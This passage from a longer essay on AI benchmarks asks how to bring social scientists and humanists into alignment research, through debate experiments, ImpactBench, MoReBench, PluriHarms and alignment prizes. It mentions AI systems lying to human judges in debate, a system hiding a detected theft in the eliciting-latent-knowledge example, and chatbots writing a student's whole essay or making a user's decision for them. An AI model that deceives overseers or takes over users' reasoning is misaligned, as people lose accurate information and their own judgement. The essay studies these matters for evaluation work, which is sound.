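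Koch and Peterson's own history gives strong evidence that AI research drifted without benchmarks. From the 1950s to the 1980s, the field's leaders couldn't agree on what intelligence was or how to recognise progress towards it. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and researchers avoided embarrassing each other in front of them. According to one history, managers relied on clues such as a speaker's body language and sweating.

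That system was also closed to outsiders. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading researcher of the period, recalled that students of a few famous professors were "in" and others were out. Benchmarks gave unknown groups and unfashionable methods a chance to prove themselves. Statistical speech recognition in the 1980s and neural networks in 2012 both overcame widespread scepticism by winning a contest. People who blame benchmarks for the dominance of neural networks need to explain why benchmarks also helped neural networks when most researchers neglected them.

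The critics' best answer is that someone had to keep working on neural networks until they could win. Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmarks "harvested what prior exploration had planted", and worry that a field organised entirely around scores will stop exploring. They admit that nobody can observe the ideas a field never pursued, and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. This argument justifies some insurance against narrowing, but a funder can't use it to work out how much.

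### What would settle the argument

The most useful evidence would come from problems that acquired a benchmark at different times. For each one, researchers could count the methods, questions and authors' disciplines for several years before and after the first benchmark, and compare these counts with those for similar problems that had the same funders and computers but no benchmark yet. If the monoculture thesis is right, variety should fall soon after the benchmark arrives, even while no method is clearly ahead. Hardt's side would expect variety to fall mainly when one method really is better, and would expect the problems without a benchmark to progress more slowly.

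It would also help to know how long good ideas go unrecognized. Researchers showed in 2007 that graphics processors could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, ImageNet appeared in 2009, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. A delay of three to five years seems fairly short. If historians found many methods that could have won but went unused for decades because nobody would fund or publish them, the case against benchmarks would be much stronger.

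As an experiment, conferences could remove the comparison tables from a random half of submissions before review, then see which papers the reviewers chose and which ones other researchers were using five years later.

### Signs an organiser can check

An organiser can't wait for that evidence, but can look for narrowing in each round.

| Warning sign | How to check | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
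| Most entries adapt the last winner | Ask entrants what system they started from | BabyLM in 2025, CASP in 2024 |
| Scores follow spending | Plot each entry's score against the computing it used | BabyLM in 2024 |
| Scores rise but experts see no improvement | Have specialists examine the top entries without seeing the scores | The Loebner Prize, the 2015 contest on particle decays |
| One discipline stops coming back | Calculate retention separately for each discipline and role | Speech researchers after DARPA's workshops ended |
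| Tracks for unusual approaches are empty | Count entries, and ask people who considered entering why they didn't | BabyLM's image and interaction tracks |

None of these signs proves harm. Nearly all the successful entrants at CASP used AlphaFold because it was much better than anything else. Copying is more worrying when the winner was only slightly ahead, or when nobody can say why it won. The signs are easier to interpret if the organiser recorded who was working on the problem, and how, before the first round.

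### Remedies

Hidden test items are the best-supported safeguard, since they make it much harder to tune a system to the answers. BabyLM releases some of its tasks only shortly before the deadline. But hidden items don't protect a discipline whose work the test doesn't measure. Replacing solved problems with harder ones, as CASP has done, keeps a contest informative but doesn't protect such a discipline either.

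Limits on computing address one cause of narrowing, the advantage of groups that can spend more. BabyLM's organisers acknowledge that their limit hasn't removed that advantage, because a rich group can still afford more trial runs. They decided against limiting computing directly, partly because measuring it is technically demanding and might discourage people from entering.

At BabyLM, two of the separate tracks for neglected approaches failed to attract enough entries. Special venues for new datasets have a similar weakness. Koch praised the one at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but told AIhub that people were already creating datasets that others didn't use. Koch also recommended grants for institutions outside the usual elite. An organiser who opens a new track probably needs to find and fund some entrants first.

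Scoring several qualities separately is more promising. SANTA's three dimensions gave both literary theorists and programmers a chance of winning, though there were only eight entries. A machine learning contest could similarly publish accuracy beside the amount of data and computing each entry used, which would restore some of the information the learning curve gave. But if the organiser then adds the scores into one total, entrants will work on whichever part is easiest to improve.

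Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences accept some papers for their originality and others for their results, and choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit. Some research funders already use lotteries in this way, but we lack evidence that lotteries make a field more varied. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) proposes a single, continuously updated and quality-controlled system for testing AI. That might well reduce cheating, but if everyone used it, the people who ran it would decide which work counted.

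BabyLM's simplest remedy is to welcome papers from people who haven't entered the competition. It also judges entrants' papers mainly on whether the work is sound, so a careful experiment with a low score can still be published. A linguist can therefore gain something from attending without having to beat GPT-BERT. The organisers could check whether this works by counting how many people who come only to present a paper return the following year, and how many later write part of the test.

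## What alignment research has asked of social scientists and humanists

Linguists helped build language research before benchmarks pushed many of them aside. Alignment research, by contrast, developed mostly among computer scientists and included few social scientists or humanists. Since 2019, alignment researchers have tried to bring them in by asking them to run experiments, describe good and bad behaviour, write grading criteria and check automated judgments. Many experts have helped with one project, but there is little evidence about how many stayed.

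### The 2019 call for social scientists

One way to align an AI system is to ask people many questions about what they want and train the system on their answers. Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that this depends on the quality of the answers, and that people are biased, often lack the relevant knowledge and have limited reasoning ability. They wanted social scientists to find out how serious these problems were and how to reduce them.

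They concentrated on a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Suppose you ask where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so you choose Bali. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy, because a good opponent will expose a lie.

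That hope depends on the judge. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing strengths and biases, so a careful judge would reach better answers than they could alone, while a prejudiced one might reward whichever system appealed to their prejudice. They suspected that debate works when the judge's ability is above some threshold, but didn't know whether most people are above it.

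In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell therefore proposed replacing the machines with people, so that two human debaters would argue in front of a human judge. This made it a pure social science experiment, which a psychologist could run without knowing any machine learning. They had seven questions:

- How good are people as judges without training?
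- Can we tell good judges from bad ones?
- Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
- Can we train people to judge better?
- Which kinds of question do people answer most reliably?
- Which rules make a debate easier to judge?
- How should several judges work together?

The answer to the last question depends heavily on the answer to the first. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and decide independently, their majority verdict is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, so adding judges makes the verdict less accurate.

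Irving and Askell's own trials showed how much they needed experienced experimenters. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge couldn't see the picture, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. However, a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI system might not find this hard, so a result that depended on this trick would not be evidence about AI systems. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, a lay judge believed the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater hadn't noticed.

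Some of the experiments were run. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues, mostly at New York University, had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. This is encouraging for debate, at least where someone knows the right answer. But Michael is a computer scientist, so the study shows that the research programme survived, not that social scientists took it up, and nobody appears to have counted how many did.

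I suspect the form of the invitation limited the response. Irving and Askell asked interested social scientists to get in touch, but had no prepared data, baseline or deadline to offer. The contests on RNA and dark matter had all three, which helped newcomers take part. A psychologist who liked the idea would have had to find a collaborator, design a task, train some debaters and then persuade a psychology journal that the work belonged in its field.

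Language models can now argue fluently about almost anything, so the original reason for using human debaters mostly no longer applies. The questions about human judges are still open, though the later projects have produced some evidence on them, largely by accident.

### ImpactBench: experts describe a behaviour

The Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans, or ImpactBench, tests whether chatbots behave in ways that help or harm the people who use them. It grew out of a workshop at MIT in October 2025. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, 80 experts from more than 40 institutions attended. The organisers then issued an open call for clinicians, teachers, legal scholars and others to propose behaviours to test.

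MIT Media Lab's *Open Submission* requires contributors to define the quality they want to measure, relate it to existing measures and cite evidence that it matters for people's wellbeing. Contributors also describe the kind of user they have in mind, including what the chatbot would and wouldn't know about that person, and write at least one message likely to bring out the behaviour. Finally, they write a yes-or-no question for an AI judge, with examples of responses that do and don't show the behaviour. None of this requires programming, but writing a question that a model will apply consistently takes skill.

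In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each source into draft metrics, which the project's own experts then revise, merge or remove. Each metric is one observable behaviour labelled good or bad. A chatbot passes by showing the behaviour if it is good or avoiding it if it is bad.

Suppose the metric is whether the chatbot invites users to reason for themselves. A second model writes three situations that test this, such as a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course and wants the chatbot to choose. Each situation has a teenage and an adult version. A third model plays the learner for up to six turns, following a plan that might include stressing the enrolment deadline on turn three. A fourth model reads the whole conversation and judges whether the chatbot ever invited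 the learner to weigh up the options, rather than only comparing the courses itself.

The first release had 809 metrics and tested each of ten chatbots in six conversations per metric, for a total of 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They did worst at supporting learning, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis statement and an outline, and the chatbot ended up writing the entire essay. These were deliberate stress tests, so the figures don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

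### How much of ImpactBench came from outside experts

The 809 metrics belong to 26 sets, most of which have recognisable origins. Adding up the published counts gives this breakdown:

| Source | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Stanford's list of potential chatbot harms | 149 |
| KORA, a child safety benchmark | 130 |
| Weval, a collection of nine benchmarks | 98 |
| HumaneBench | 25 |
| Five sets that share a name with published benchmarks, including LegalBench | 130 |
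| Two sets that the team identifies as submissions | 30 |
| The other 15 sets | 247 |

About two thirds of the metrics therefore seem to derive from existing work. Only 30, on emotional dependence and on letting a chatbot do one's thinking, clearly came from submissions to the open call. Some of the 247 metrics in neither group probably did too, so the open call could account for anywhere from about 4% to about a third of the total. Much of the existing work also came from experts, but ImpactBench didn't recruit them. A language model drafted all the metrics, including those based on submissions.

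MIT Media Lab thanks 14 people and three organisations for contributing benchmarks or expertise. The people include a physician, a researcher in human-computer interaction and three people from RAND, a research institute. That is a respectable result for a new project, but we'd need to know how many had already worked on AI and how many contribute again.

In return for submitting a benchmark, contributors get data on how it performs, including on private transcripts they couldn't otherwise use, and an audience of regulators, lawyers and companies. The submission page doesn't mention money or authorship. Contributors also can't withdraw a benchmark afterwards, because the organisers will have spent resources analysing it. An academic who needs publications might reasonably prefer a contest like PreFer, which offered co-authorship.

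Contributors also have limited control over the definition. A language model drafts the metrics and writes what the team calls an interpretive clause, a rule for how the judge should handle mixed evidence. In one conversation about a job offer, a chatbot helped the user weigh the options, then said "Turn down this offer," and later admitted that it had been too certain. A psychologist might want to settle whether that counts as making the decision for the user. Contributors don't write the clause, though they could presumably comment on one they disliked, since the metrics are public.

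### What happened when experts checked the verdicts

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked their work more thoroughly than most benchmark builders. Ten internal experts reviewed scenarios for about a tenth of the metrics and rated 76% of the scenarios good or very good. The experts agreed with the AI judge's verdict in 80.5% of the cases they examined, disagreed in 6.9%, and were unsure about the rest. The judge also graded the same conversations three times and gave 82.5% of them the same verdict each time.

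Nineteen outside experts, mainly in psychology, communication and related fields, then supplied 297 ratings on 18 metrics. The AI judge agreed with the majority of the experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. This figure seems to come from only the 36 conversations that had more than one reviewer, since a majority requires several.

The experts agreed much less on some behaviours than on others. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges.

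| Behaviour | Judges | Pairs who agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests breaks or limits | 4 | 70.4% | 0.538 |
| Corrects false impressions of intimacy | 5 | 73.3% | 0.521 |
| Encourages real-world social connection | 5 | 70.0% | 0.497 |
| Supports learning step by step | 5 | 44.4% | 0.121 |

Each row covers only nine conversations, so the exact values are uncertain. But the alpha of 0.121 for learning is close to chance agreement, and learning is the area where ImpactBench's results look worst. If experts can't agree on whether a chatbot supported someone's learning, a low pass rate is hard to interpret.

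Their comments help to explain the disagreement. Some reviewers distinguished between supporting a learner's reasoning and giving step-by-step instructions. Others asked whether "real-world" connection includes talking to people online, or whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. The organisers had recruited the reviewers as judges, but the reviewers questioned the definitions they were given. Ten of their 33 assessments of whole metrics recommended changing the metric's label, which suggests that organisers would benefit from consulting the panel before running the benchmark's conversations, of which there were 48,540 in this case.

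A set of metrics for whether chatbots intrude on users' planning shows what can go wrong otherwise. All ten chatbots tested failed all seven of the negative metrics in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sensibly say they need to audit the rubric before blaming the models.

### MoReBench: philosophers write the mark scheme

ImpactBench's contributors describe a behaviour once, and models apply it to many situations. For *MoReBench*, a benchmark of moral reasoning, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) hired 53 experts in moral philosophy to write separate grading criteria for each case. Nearly two thirds had doctorates, and the others had relevant professional experience. Just over half lived in the United States, and 74% were men.

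The benchmark has 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to act. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. The team took most of the dilemmas from existing collections and used language models to extend some of them. The philosophers' main job was to say what good reasoning about each dilemma would include.

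They wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion covers one consideration and has a weight from −3 (seriously harmful) to +3 (essential). A second expert reviewed every rubric. A response scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and avoids all the negative ones. If a rubric had three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3, a response that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 6 of 8 points, for a score of 75.

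This lets philosophers grade the reasoning without agreeing on the conclusion. To check that the rubrics were even-handed, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two groups of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the rubrics didn't noticeably favour either side. Both averages were low because even experts trying to write a good analysis in about 500 words fell far short of covering everything that other experts had put in the rubric.

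A language model grades the responses here too. Two human experts who checked the same responses agreed well on which criteria each had met, with a kappa of 0.75, much higher than the alphas on ImpactBench's panel. The tasks and statistics differ, but the contrast fits a plausible answer to Irving and Askell's question about what people judge reliably. People may agree more easily on whether a response mentions the patients' interests than on whether it "supports learning". The two experts were applying criteria that someone else had chosen, so their agreement doesn't show that philosophers agree on which points belong in the rubric.

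Across 14 models, the written reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against each other. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, one model failed to identify that students who relied on the tutor might think less independently and so do worse in tournaments. Larger models often scored below smaller ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues suggest this is because smaller models write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion.

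### A philosopher's reply

Zhu and Lazar (2026) think these results make the models look worse than they are. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at Johns Hopkins, and Menghang Zhu works in the philosophy school at Renmin University. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, they argue that a good moral analysis selects and organises the relevant points, so a response can miss many of a rubric's criteria without being bad.

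They also asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. Rubrics by three leading models contained between 84% and 89% of the points in the human ones, while the models' open-ended answers had covered only about 70%. So the models could evidently identify most of the considerations when asked for a list. But small, old models also managed 81% to 86%, so I doubt that listing considerations is a demanding test of moral reasoning.

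Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human-written criteria broke MoReBench's own rules. Under those rules, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include, without being tied to one line of argument. A language model checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and rewrote the 44% it judged to have failed, and a second model reviewed the changes. Under the new rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

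The rise in scores shows that they depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because a more general criterion is usually easier to meet. After the rewrite, one of the smallest models tested scored 89.0, slightly above a far larger one from the same company. Small models may be that good at moral analysis, or the test may have become too easy to tell the models apart. Models similar to the ones being graded also decided which criteria were faulty. A better check would be to show the original philosophers both versions of the criteria, unlabeled, and ask which they would defend.

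The exchange is encouraging as an example of recruitment. Chiu and colleagues had published half of their dilemmas and rubrics, so Zhu and Lazar, two critics from philosophy, could rebuild the benchmark and show what difference their changes made, much as Axelrod's critics could rerun his tournament with different rules. Zhu and Lazar acted as definers without being invited. However, Lazar was already studying the moral competence of AI, so MoReBench didn't bring him to the subject.

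### PluriHarms: disagreement as data

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the disagreement between judges that organisers usually resolve by rewriting the rubric or taking the majority view. They had 100 people, recruited through the survey site Prolific, rate how harmful it would be to give an AI system each of 150 prompts. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather, to 100, for a question about trafficking children. Participants were asked to rate everything else according to their own values.

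Li and colleagues chose requests that would divide people. Starting from 5,692 existing prompts, they had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150 that covered many subjects and came mostly from the middle of the range. One is a question about which objects academic studies most often record in cases of self-harm, which either a researcher or someone in danger might need to know. The intended level of harm correlated reasonably well with people's average ratings, at 0.59.

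Everyone also answered questionnaires, most of them borrowed from psychology, about their values, moral concerns and empathy. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Features of the request, such as whether it involved children or crime, explained about 27%.

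Li and colleagues say the effect of traits is small partly by design, because the requests varied so much. Even so, a demographically balanced panel may not capture the main disagreements, since people with similar backgrounds evidently rate the same request quite differently. Safety models predicted the ratings better when Li and colleagues adapted them to individual raters, but the predictions still had plenty of room to improve.

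PluriHarms comes closest to what Irving and Askell wanted, because it studies how people judge. Li and colleagues deliberately picked contentious requests, so it doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary ones. Its raters were members of the public doing a paid task, so they weren't recruited in the sense used here. Social science contributed mainly to the design. Sydney Levine, a cognitive scientist, is an author of both PluriHarms and MoReBench. Organisers should look for this kind of repeated involvement, although neither benchmark seems to have been her reason for entering the field.

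### Who does which job

| | Defines what to measure | Writes the test material | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpactBench | Contributors, earlier benchmarks and the core team | Language models | A language model; experts check a sample |
| MoReBench | The research team overall, philosophers for each case | Earlier collections, models and experts; philosophers write the criteria | A language model; experts check a sample |
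| PluriHarms | The research team, with each rater's own idea of harm | A language model | 100 members of the public |

People did the judging in TREC's legal track and in SANTA, the contest on narrative levels. ImpactBench and MoReBench use language models for most of it, because no panel could read 48,540 conversations and because the models are inexpensive. The model that grades MoReBench cost $1.91 for a test run of about 7,000 verdicts.

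Having a model read transcripts saves experts work, but it also makes it harder to draw them into the research. Some lawyers learned what search software could and couldn't do by reading documents for hours as TREC volunteers. An expert who fills in a form and receives a table of results learns much less. LegalBench has the same drawback, since its lawyers wrote questions that a program could mark. Organisers who want experts to stay could ask them to read some transcripts even when a model could do it, starting with those on which the model and the experts disagree.

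Using a model as the judge may also make the grading unfair. ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten chatbots it graded. It came second overall on both the positive and the negative metrics, behind another model from the same family. Both models may well deserve their places, but language models sometimes favour answers that resemble their own. Grading a sample with another company's model would be an inexpensive way to check for this bias.

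### Prizes for alignment work

Alignment researchers have also run open contests. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. Its standard example is a system guarding a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the owner still sees a diamond on the screen, but the system may have detected the theft. Entrants proposed ways to train the system to report the theft, and the organisers looked for cases in which each proposal would fail. They received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

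Anyone could enter without a computer or a dataset, and a philosopher might be good at finding the counterexamples. But entrants first had to understand a long technical report, and they had no score for checking their own progress.

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, were item writers. They looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and the organisers published 11 of the resulting datasets. This work should have suited psychologists, who are used to designing questions that expose weaknesses in reasoning. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, so its entrants were definers, though they had to build a working benchmark, not just propose one.

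None of the three organisers appears to have published a breakdown of what the entrants had trained in, or of who was still working on alignment a few years later. Lists of winners leave out nearly everyone who entered, so they don't show whether the contests recruited quite a few outsiders or hardly any. The organisers could still find out by writing to all the entrants.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

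Experts may be reluctant to spend time on a benchmark if its score doesn't mean much. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for known risks, using triggers chosen in advance. Only two test for wholly unforeseen behaviour. About a third state which risks they leave out.

Their other main complaint is that 79% of the benchmarks rely on pass or fail rates, which ignore how bad a failure is and how often the situation comes up. Safety engineers would want something closer to

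expected harm = conversations × how often the situation arises × failure rate × severity

Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations a month and fail 5% of the time when a user is in crisis. If users in crisis account for 1 in 1,000 of one chatbot's conversations and 1 in 10,000 of the other's, the first will fail 50 people a month and the second 5, but their benchmark scores would be the same. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for doing so.

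ImpactBench is open to the same criticism. Calling a user by a pet name and encouraging a user to withdraw from other people each count as one failed metric. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no verdict hides differences in severity. Clinicians could help a lot here, because they are used to deciding which symptoms are urgent.

A different worry is that a safety score may mostly reflect how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined measure of their general ability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with ability. A company could then report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. Some of the benchmarks didn't follow this pattern, so the criticism applies only to particular tests.

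MoReBench seems to avoid this problem, because its scores barely correlated with scores on four popular tests of ability and user preference. But a low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures something worthwhile. It may measure something trivial, such as how much a model writes. Chiu and colleagues also published a version that corrects for length, and with that correction the largest model scored highest in most model families.

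ImpactBench's 26 sets come from different disciplines, yet they tend to rank the models in a similar order. A typical set's ranking of the ten models correlated with their ranking on all the other sets at 0.73 for positive metrics and 0.80 for negative ones. The clearest exception was financial advice, where the order on positive metrics was partly reversed. General ability can't fully explain the similarity, since Claude Sonnet 5 beat the larger Claude Opus 5. The sets may measure the same real quality, such as holding firm under pressure, or the common judge and simulated users may have made them more alike than their authors intended. If the judge and simulated users are responsible, the scores only partly reflect the constructs that contributors carefully defined.

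Some of these faults are fixable, and the newer benchmarks show signs of progress. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical tests, whereas ImpactBench, MoReBench and PluriHarms all use them. Wallach and colleagues advise settling what a concept means before building an instrument to measure it. That would probably have helped with ImpactBench's learning metric, where the experts disagreed about the concept itself.

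Better definitions and statistics wouldn't show that a high score is good for anyone. As Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say, a chatbot that passes a test of supporting autonomy hasn't been shown to make its users more autonomous. Finding out would require randomly assigning people to high- or low-scoring chatbots, following them for months and measuring how they make decisions. Unlike most benchmark builders, psychologists and sociologists know how to run that kind of study.

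## Designing an alignment benchmark for social scientists and humanists

An organiser who wants social scientists and humanists to work on alignment should make several design choices before collecting test material. ImpactBench's outside reviewers questioned some of its definitions only after the team had run the tests, when changing them would have been expensive.

An invented benchmark can show how the choices fit together. Historians, philosophers and psychologists build it to test whether a chatbot respects a user's own reasoning. Forty scholars write six items each, and three colleagues rate each item. Writing an item takes two hours and rating one takes 20 minutes, so the 240 items and 720 ratings take 720 hours in total, or 18 per scholar. At $100 an hour, the work costs $72,000. All the figures for this benchmark, here and below, are invented, and a real organiser would replace them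 with figures from a pilot.

In each item, a user describes a problem and their thinking so far, and a chatbot replies. For example, a woman has concluded from three old letters that her great-grandfather left his village because of a debt, although her family has always said he was avoiding the army. When she asks the chatbot what it thinks, it points out that one letter is undated, then says he was probably avoiding the army. The raters judge whether that reply respected her reasoning.

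### Deciding whether to build a benchmark at all

Nobody seems to have compared benchmarks with essay prizes, fellowships or hires as ways of bringing in a discipline. The nearest evidence is in Zaghouani's (2026) *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, a look back at twenty years of building language resources for Arabic. Datasets attracted little outside interest when his group simply released them, but when the group ran a shared task on the same data, people took part, and some kept collaborating for years on other work. This is one organiser's memory of his own projects, and most participants were presumably language researchers already. Still, an organiser who can only publish a dataset probably shouldn't expect it to bring anyone in.

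| Tool | Best suited to | What $72,000 might buy | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay prize | A question nobody has stated clearly yet | Ten $5,000 prizes and some paid judging | Good essays that nobody follows up |
| Fellowship | Work that takes a year to learn | Roughly one junior fellow for a year | The fellow carries on with their old research |
| Hire | Frequent decisions that need an expert in the room | Roughly one junior salary for a year | The expert only sees finished work |
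| Benchmark | Many small judgements that people can make alone and then compare | 40 scholars for 18 hours each | Contributors never ask what happened to their items |

An afternoon's trial can help with this choice. The organiser gives five scholars ten real chatbot replies and asks them whether each reply respects the user's reasoning. If the scholars can't work out what they disagree about, the question needs essays or a workshop first. If they agree about everything, the organiser should hire one of them to do the job alone. A benchmark makes the most sense when they disagree about some of the replies and can explain why.

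Fellowships can also complement a benchmark. Contestants in the Vesuvius Challenge stayed on partly because the organisers gave them jobs, so it would be sensible to reserve some money for one or two fellowships for the best contributors.

### Choosing the disciplines and their role

The organiser should choose disciplines that supply judgement the benchmark lacks. Historians are used to people drawing conclusions from patchy evidence. Philosophers have thought hard about the difference between persuading someone and manipulating them. Psychologists know how easily a confident answer changes someone's mind, and how to measure the change. But using all three leaves only 13 or 14 people from each, which makes it harder to tell a discipline's view from the views of the individuals who happened to join.

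At least some of the social scientists and humanists should be definers. The teaching consultants in Szymanski's study found that role hard because they knew little about AI, so each group also needs a colleague who knows how chatbots tend to fail.

The quickest way to fill 40 places is to email people who already write about AI ethics. That might produce a good benchmark, but it would bring almost nobody new into the field. The hypothetical organiser therefore reserves 30 places for newcomers, meaning people who have published nothing on AI in the past three years. Sixty suitable newcomers apply, and the organiser chooses 30 of them by lot. The other 30 agree to answer a short survey two years later, which will help show whether the benchmark made any difference.

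If one discipline writes the definition while the others only fill in forms, they are serving as item writers, even if the organiser calls them definers. The organiser could detect this by counting how many suggestions from each discipline changed the definition.

### Letting the disciplines define the construct

"Respects a user's own reasoning" could mean several things. A historian might ask whether the reply lays out the evidence and leaves the user to weigh it. A philosopher might ask whether the reply gives reasons that the user could examine and reject, a standard that would allow blunt disagreement. A psychologist might ask whether the user can explain her conclusion in her own words afterwards, which can't be learned from a transcript.

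Zaghouani met the same difficulty in CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks on fact-checking. Annotators had to decide which claims were worth checking, and their disagreements revealed different ideas of what that meant. A claim might deserve checking because it is important, because someone could verify it, or because a particular audience is likely to believe it. Several teams ended up writing useful papers about what the task should be, but only after labelling had started.

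The hypothetical organiser starts with this debate over definitions. Three scholars from each discipline write a two-page definition and apply it to the same 20 conversations, which takes each of the nine scholars about two days and costs $14,400 in total. The conversations that are judged differently under different definitions show why the choice of definition matters. SANTA's organisers had to choose a single winner, but a benchmark of 240 items can keep two definitions and report a score for each. The psychologists' definition would need a separate study of real users, and the organiser should say so at the start.

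Someone who might use the results should also be involved by now. In 2018 Zaghouani published a collection of social media posts for detecting depression among young Arabic speakers. Programs trained on it did reasonably well on the test data and other researchers cited the paper, but no clinicians had helped to plan the collection, and as far as he knows no clinic ever used it. He now recommends signing an agreement with a clinical partner before labeling begins. For a chatbot benchmark, the equivalent would be a developer or regulator who promises to look at the scores.

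When this step has gone wrong, raters argue about the question they have to answer more than about the chatbot's reply.

### Choosing what people submit

Items are the easiest contribution to ask for, because 40 people can write them separately and each takes only a couple of hours, but they give contributors the least influence. A rubric records why an answer is good, but the dispute over MoReBench showed how much scores can depend on the wording of the criteria. Writing a guideline is closer to ordinary scholarship and gives the writer more say, though few people will have time to write one, and SANTA attracted only eight. A critique requires almost nothing from the organiser and gives someone who rejects the whole idea a reason to take part, but the organiser can't test a chatbot with critiques alone.

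In the invented benchmark, each scholar submits six items, each with half a page of commentary explaining what a good reply must take into account. Scholars may replace two of the items with a 1,000-word critique of the definition. The organiser answers every critique in public and says what changed as a result. Contributors may use a language model to draft the conversations, but they write the commentaries themselves, because that is the work most likely to teach them something about the problem.

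If several critiques contain the same complaint, the definition needs more work. If nobody submits a critique, the organiser should ask why, because contributors may have concluded that criticism wouldn't change anything.

### Setting the cost of entry

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a benchmark to which experts submit questions as pull requests, which are proposals to change the files in a shared programming project. Two other experts review each set of questions, and every question carries a marker string that helps people detect whether it has leaked into a model's training data. The review and the marker are worth copying, but pull requests would put off many historians, and a web form would work just as well.

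A series of shared tasks called LeWiDi ("learning with disagreements") gives some idea of how many people drop out before submitting. Entrants build programs that predict how human raters will disagree. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that over 100 teams downloaded the data for the first round, in 2021, but few took part. They suspect that the baselines were too hard to beat, or that entrants needed to know about both language and images. The second round used only text, and more than 130 groups registered and 30 submitted predictions. For the third, the organisers kept the baselines simple. Registrations fell to 53, and 15 teams submitted.

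The topics also changed between rounds, so these numbers don't show which barrier mattered. They do suggest that perhaps a quarter of volunteers who sign up will finish. Paying each scholar $1,800 for 18 hours would presumably raise that share.

Joining should take enough work that contributors learn something about the problem, but the first step can be small. Each scholar writes one item, gets comments within a week, and then decides whether to write the other five. The organiser counts how many people leave at each stage and asks them why.

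Some of the burden of taking part comes from bad organisation. Respondents to the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues complained about organisers who changed the scoring rule halfway through a task or didn't reply to questions. The organisers of the invented benchmark freeze its definition before the main round and pay someone to answer emails.

### Scoring that keeps reasoned disagreement

The 720 ratings cover only one chatbot reply per item. Asking the scholars to rate a second chatbot would take another 240 hours and cost $24,000, so a language model will have to do most of the judging. The scholars' ratings will then serve mainly to check the model's ratings.

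The simplest check is to compare the AI judge with the majority of the experts, but this can leave out items on which the experts split evenly. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, dropped 26 of its 190 items for this reason when it measured its judge's agreement with the majority of four experts. It also compared the judge with the majority of three experts at a time, who can't tie. The judge's kappa with those majorities averaged 0.46, close to the remaining expert's 0.52, while two other language models scored 0.43 and 0.34. Dropping ties is reasonable when the aim is to match a majority, but on a contested idea such as respect for someone's reasoning, the ties may be the items most worth studying.

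LeWiDi's organisers use two methods that keep the disagreement. In one, a program predicts what share of the raters will give each answer, and the score is its distance from the real shares:

distance = sum over the possible answers of |real share − predicted share|

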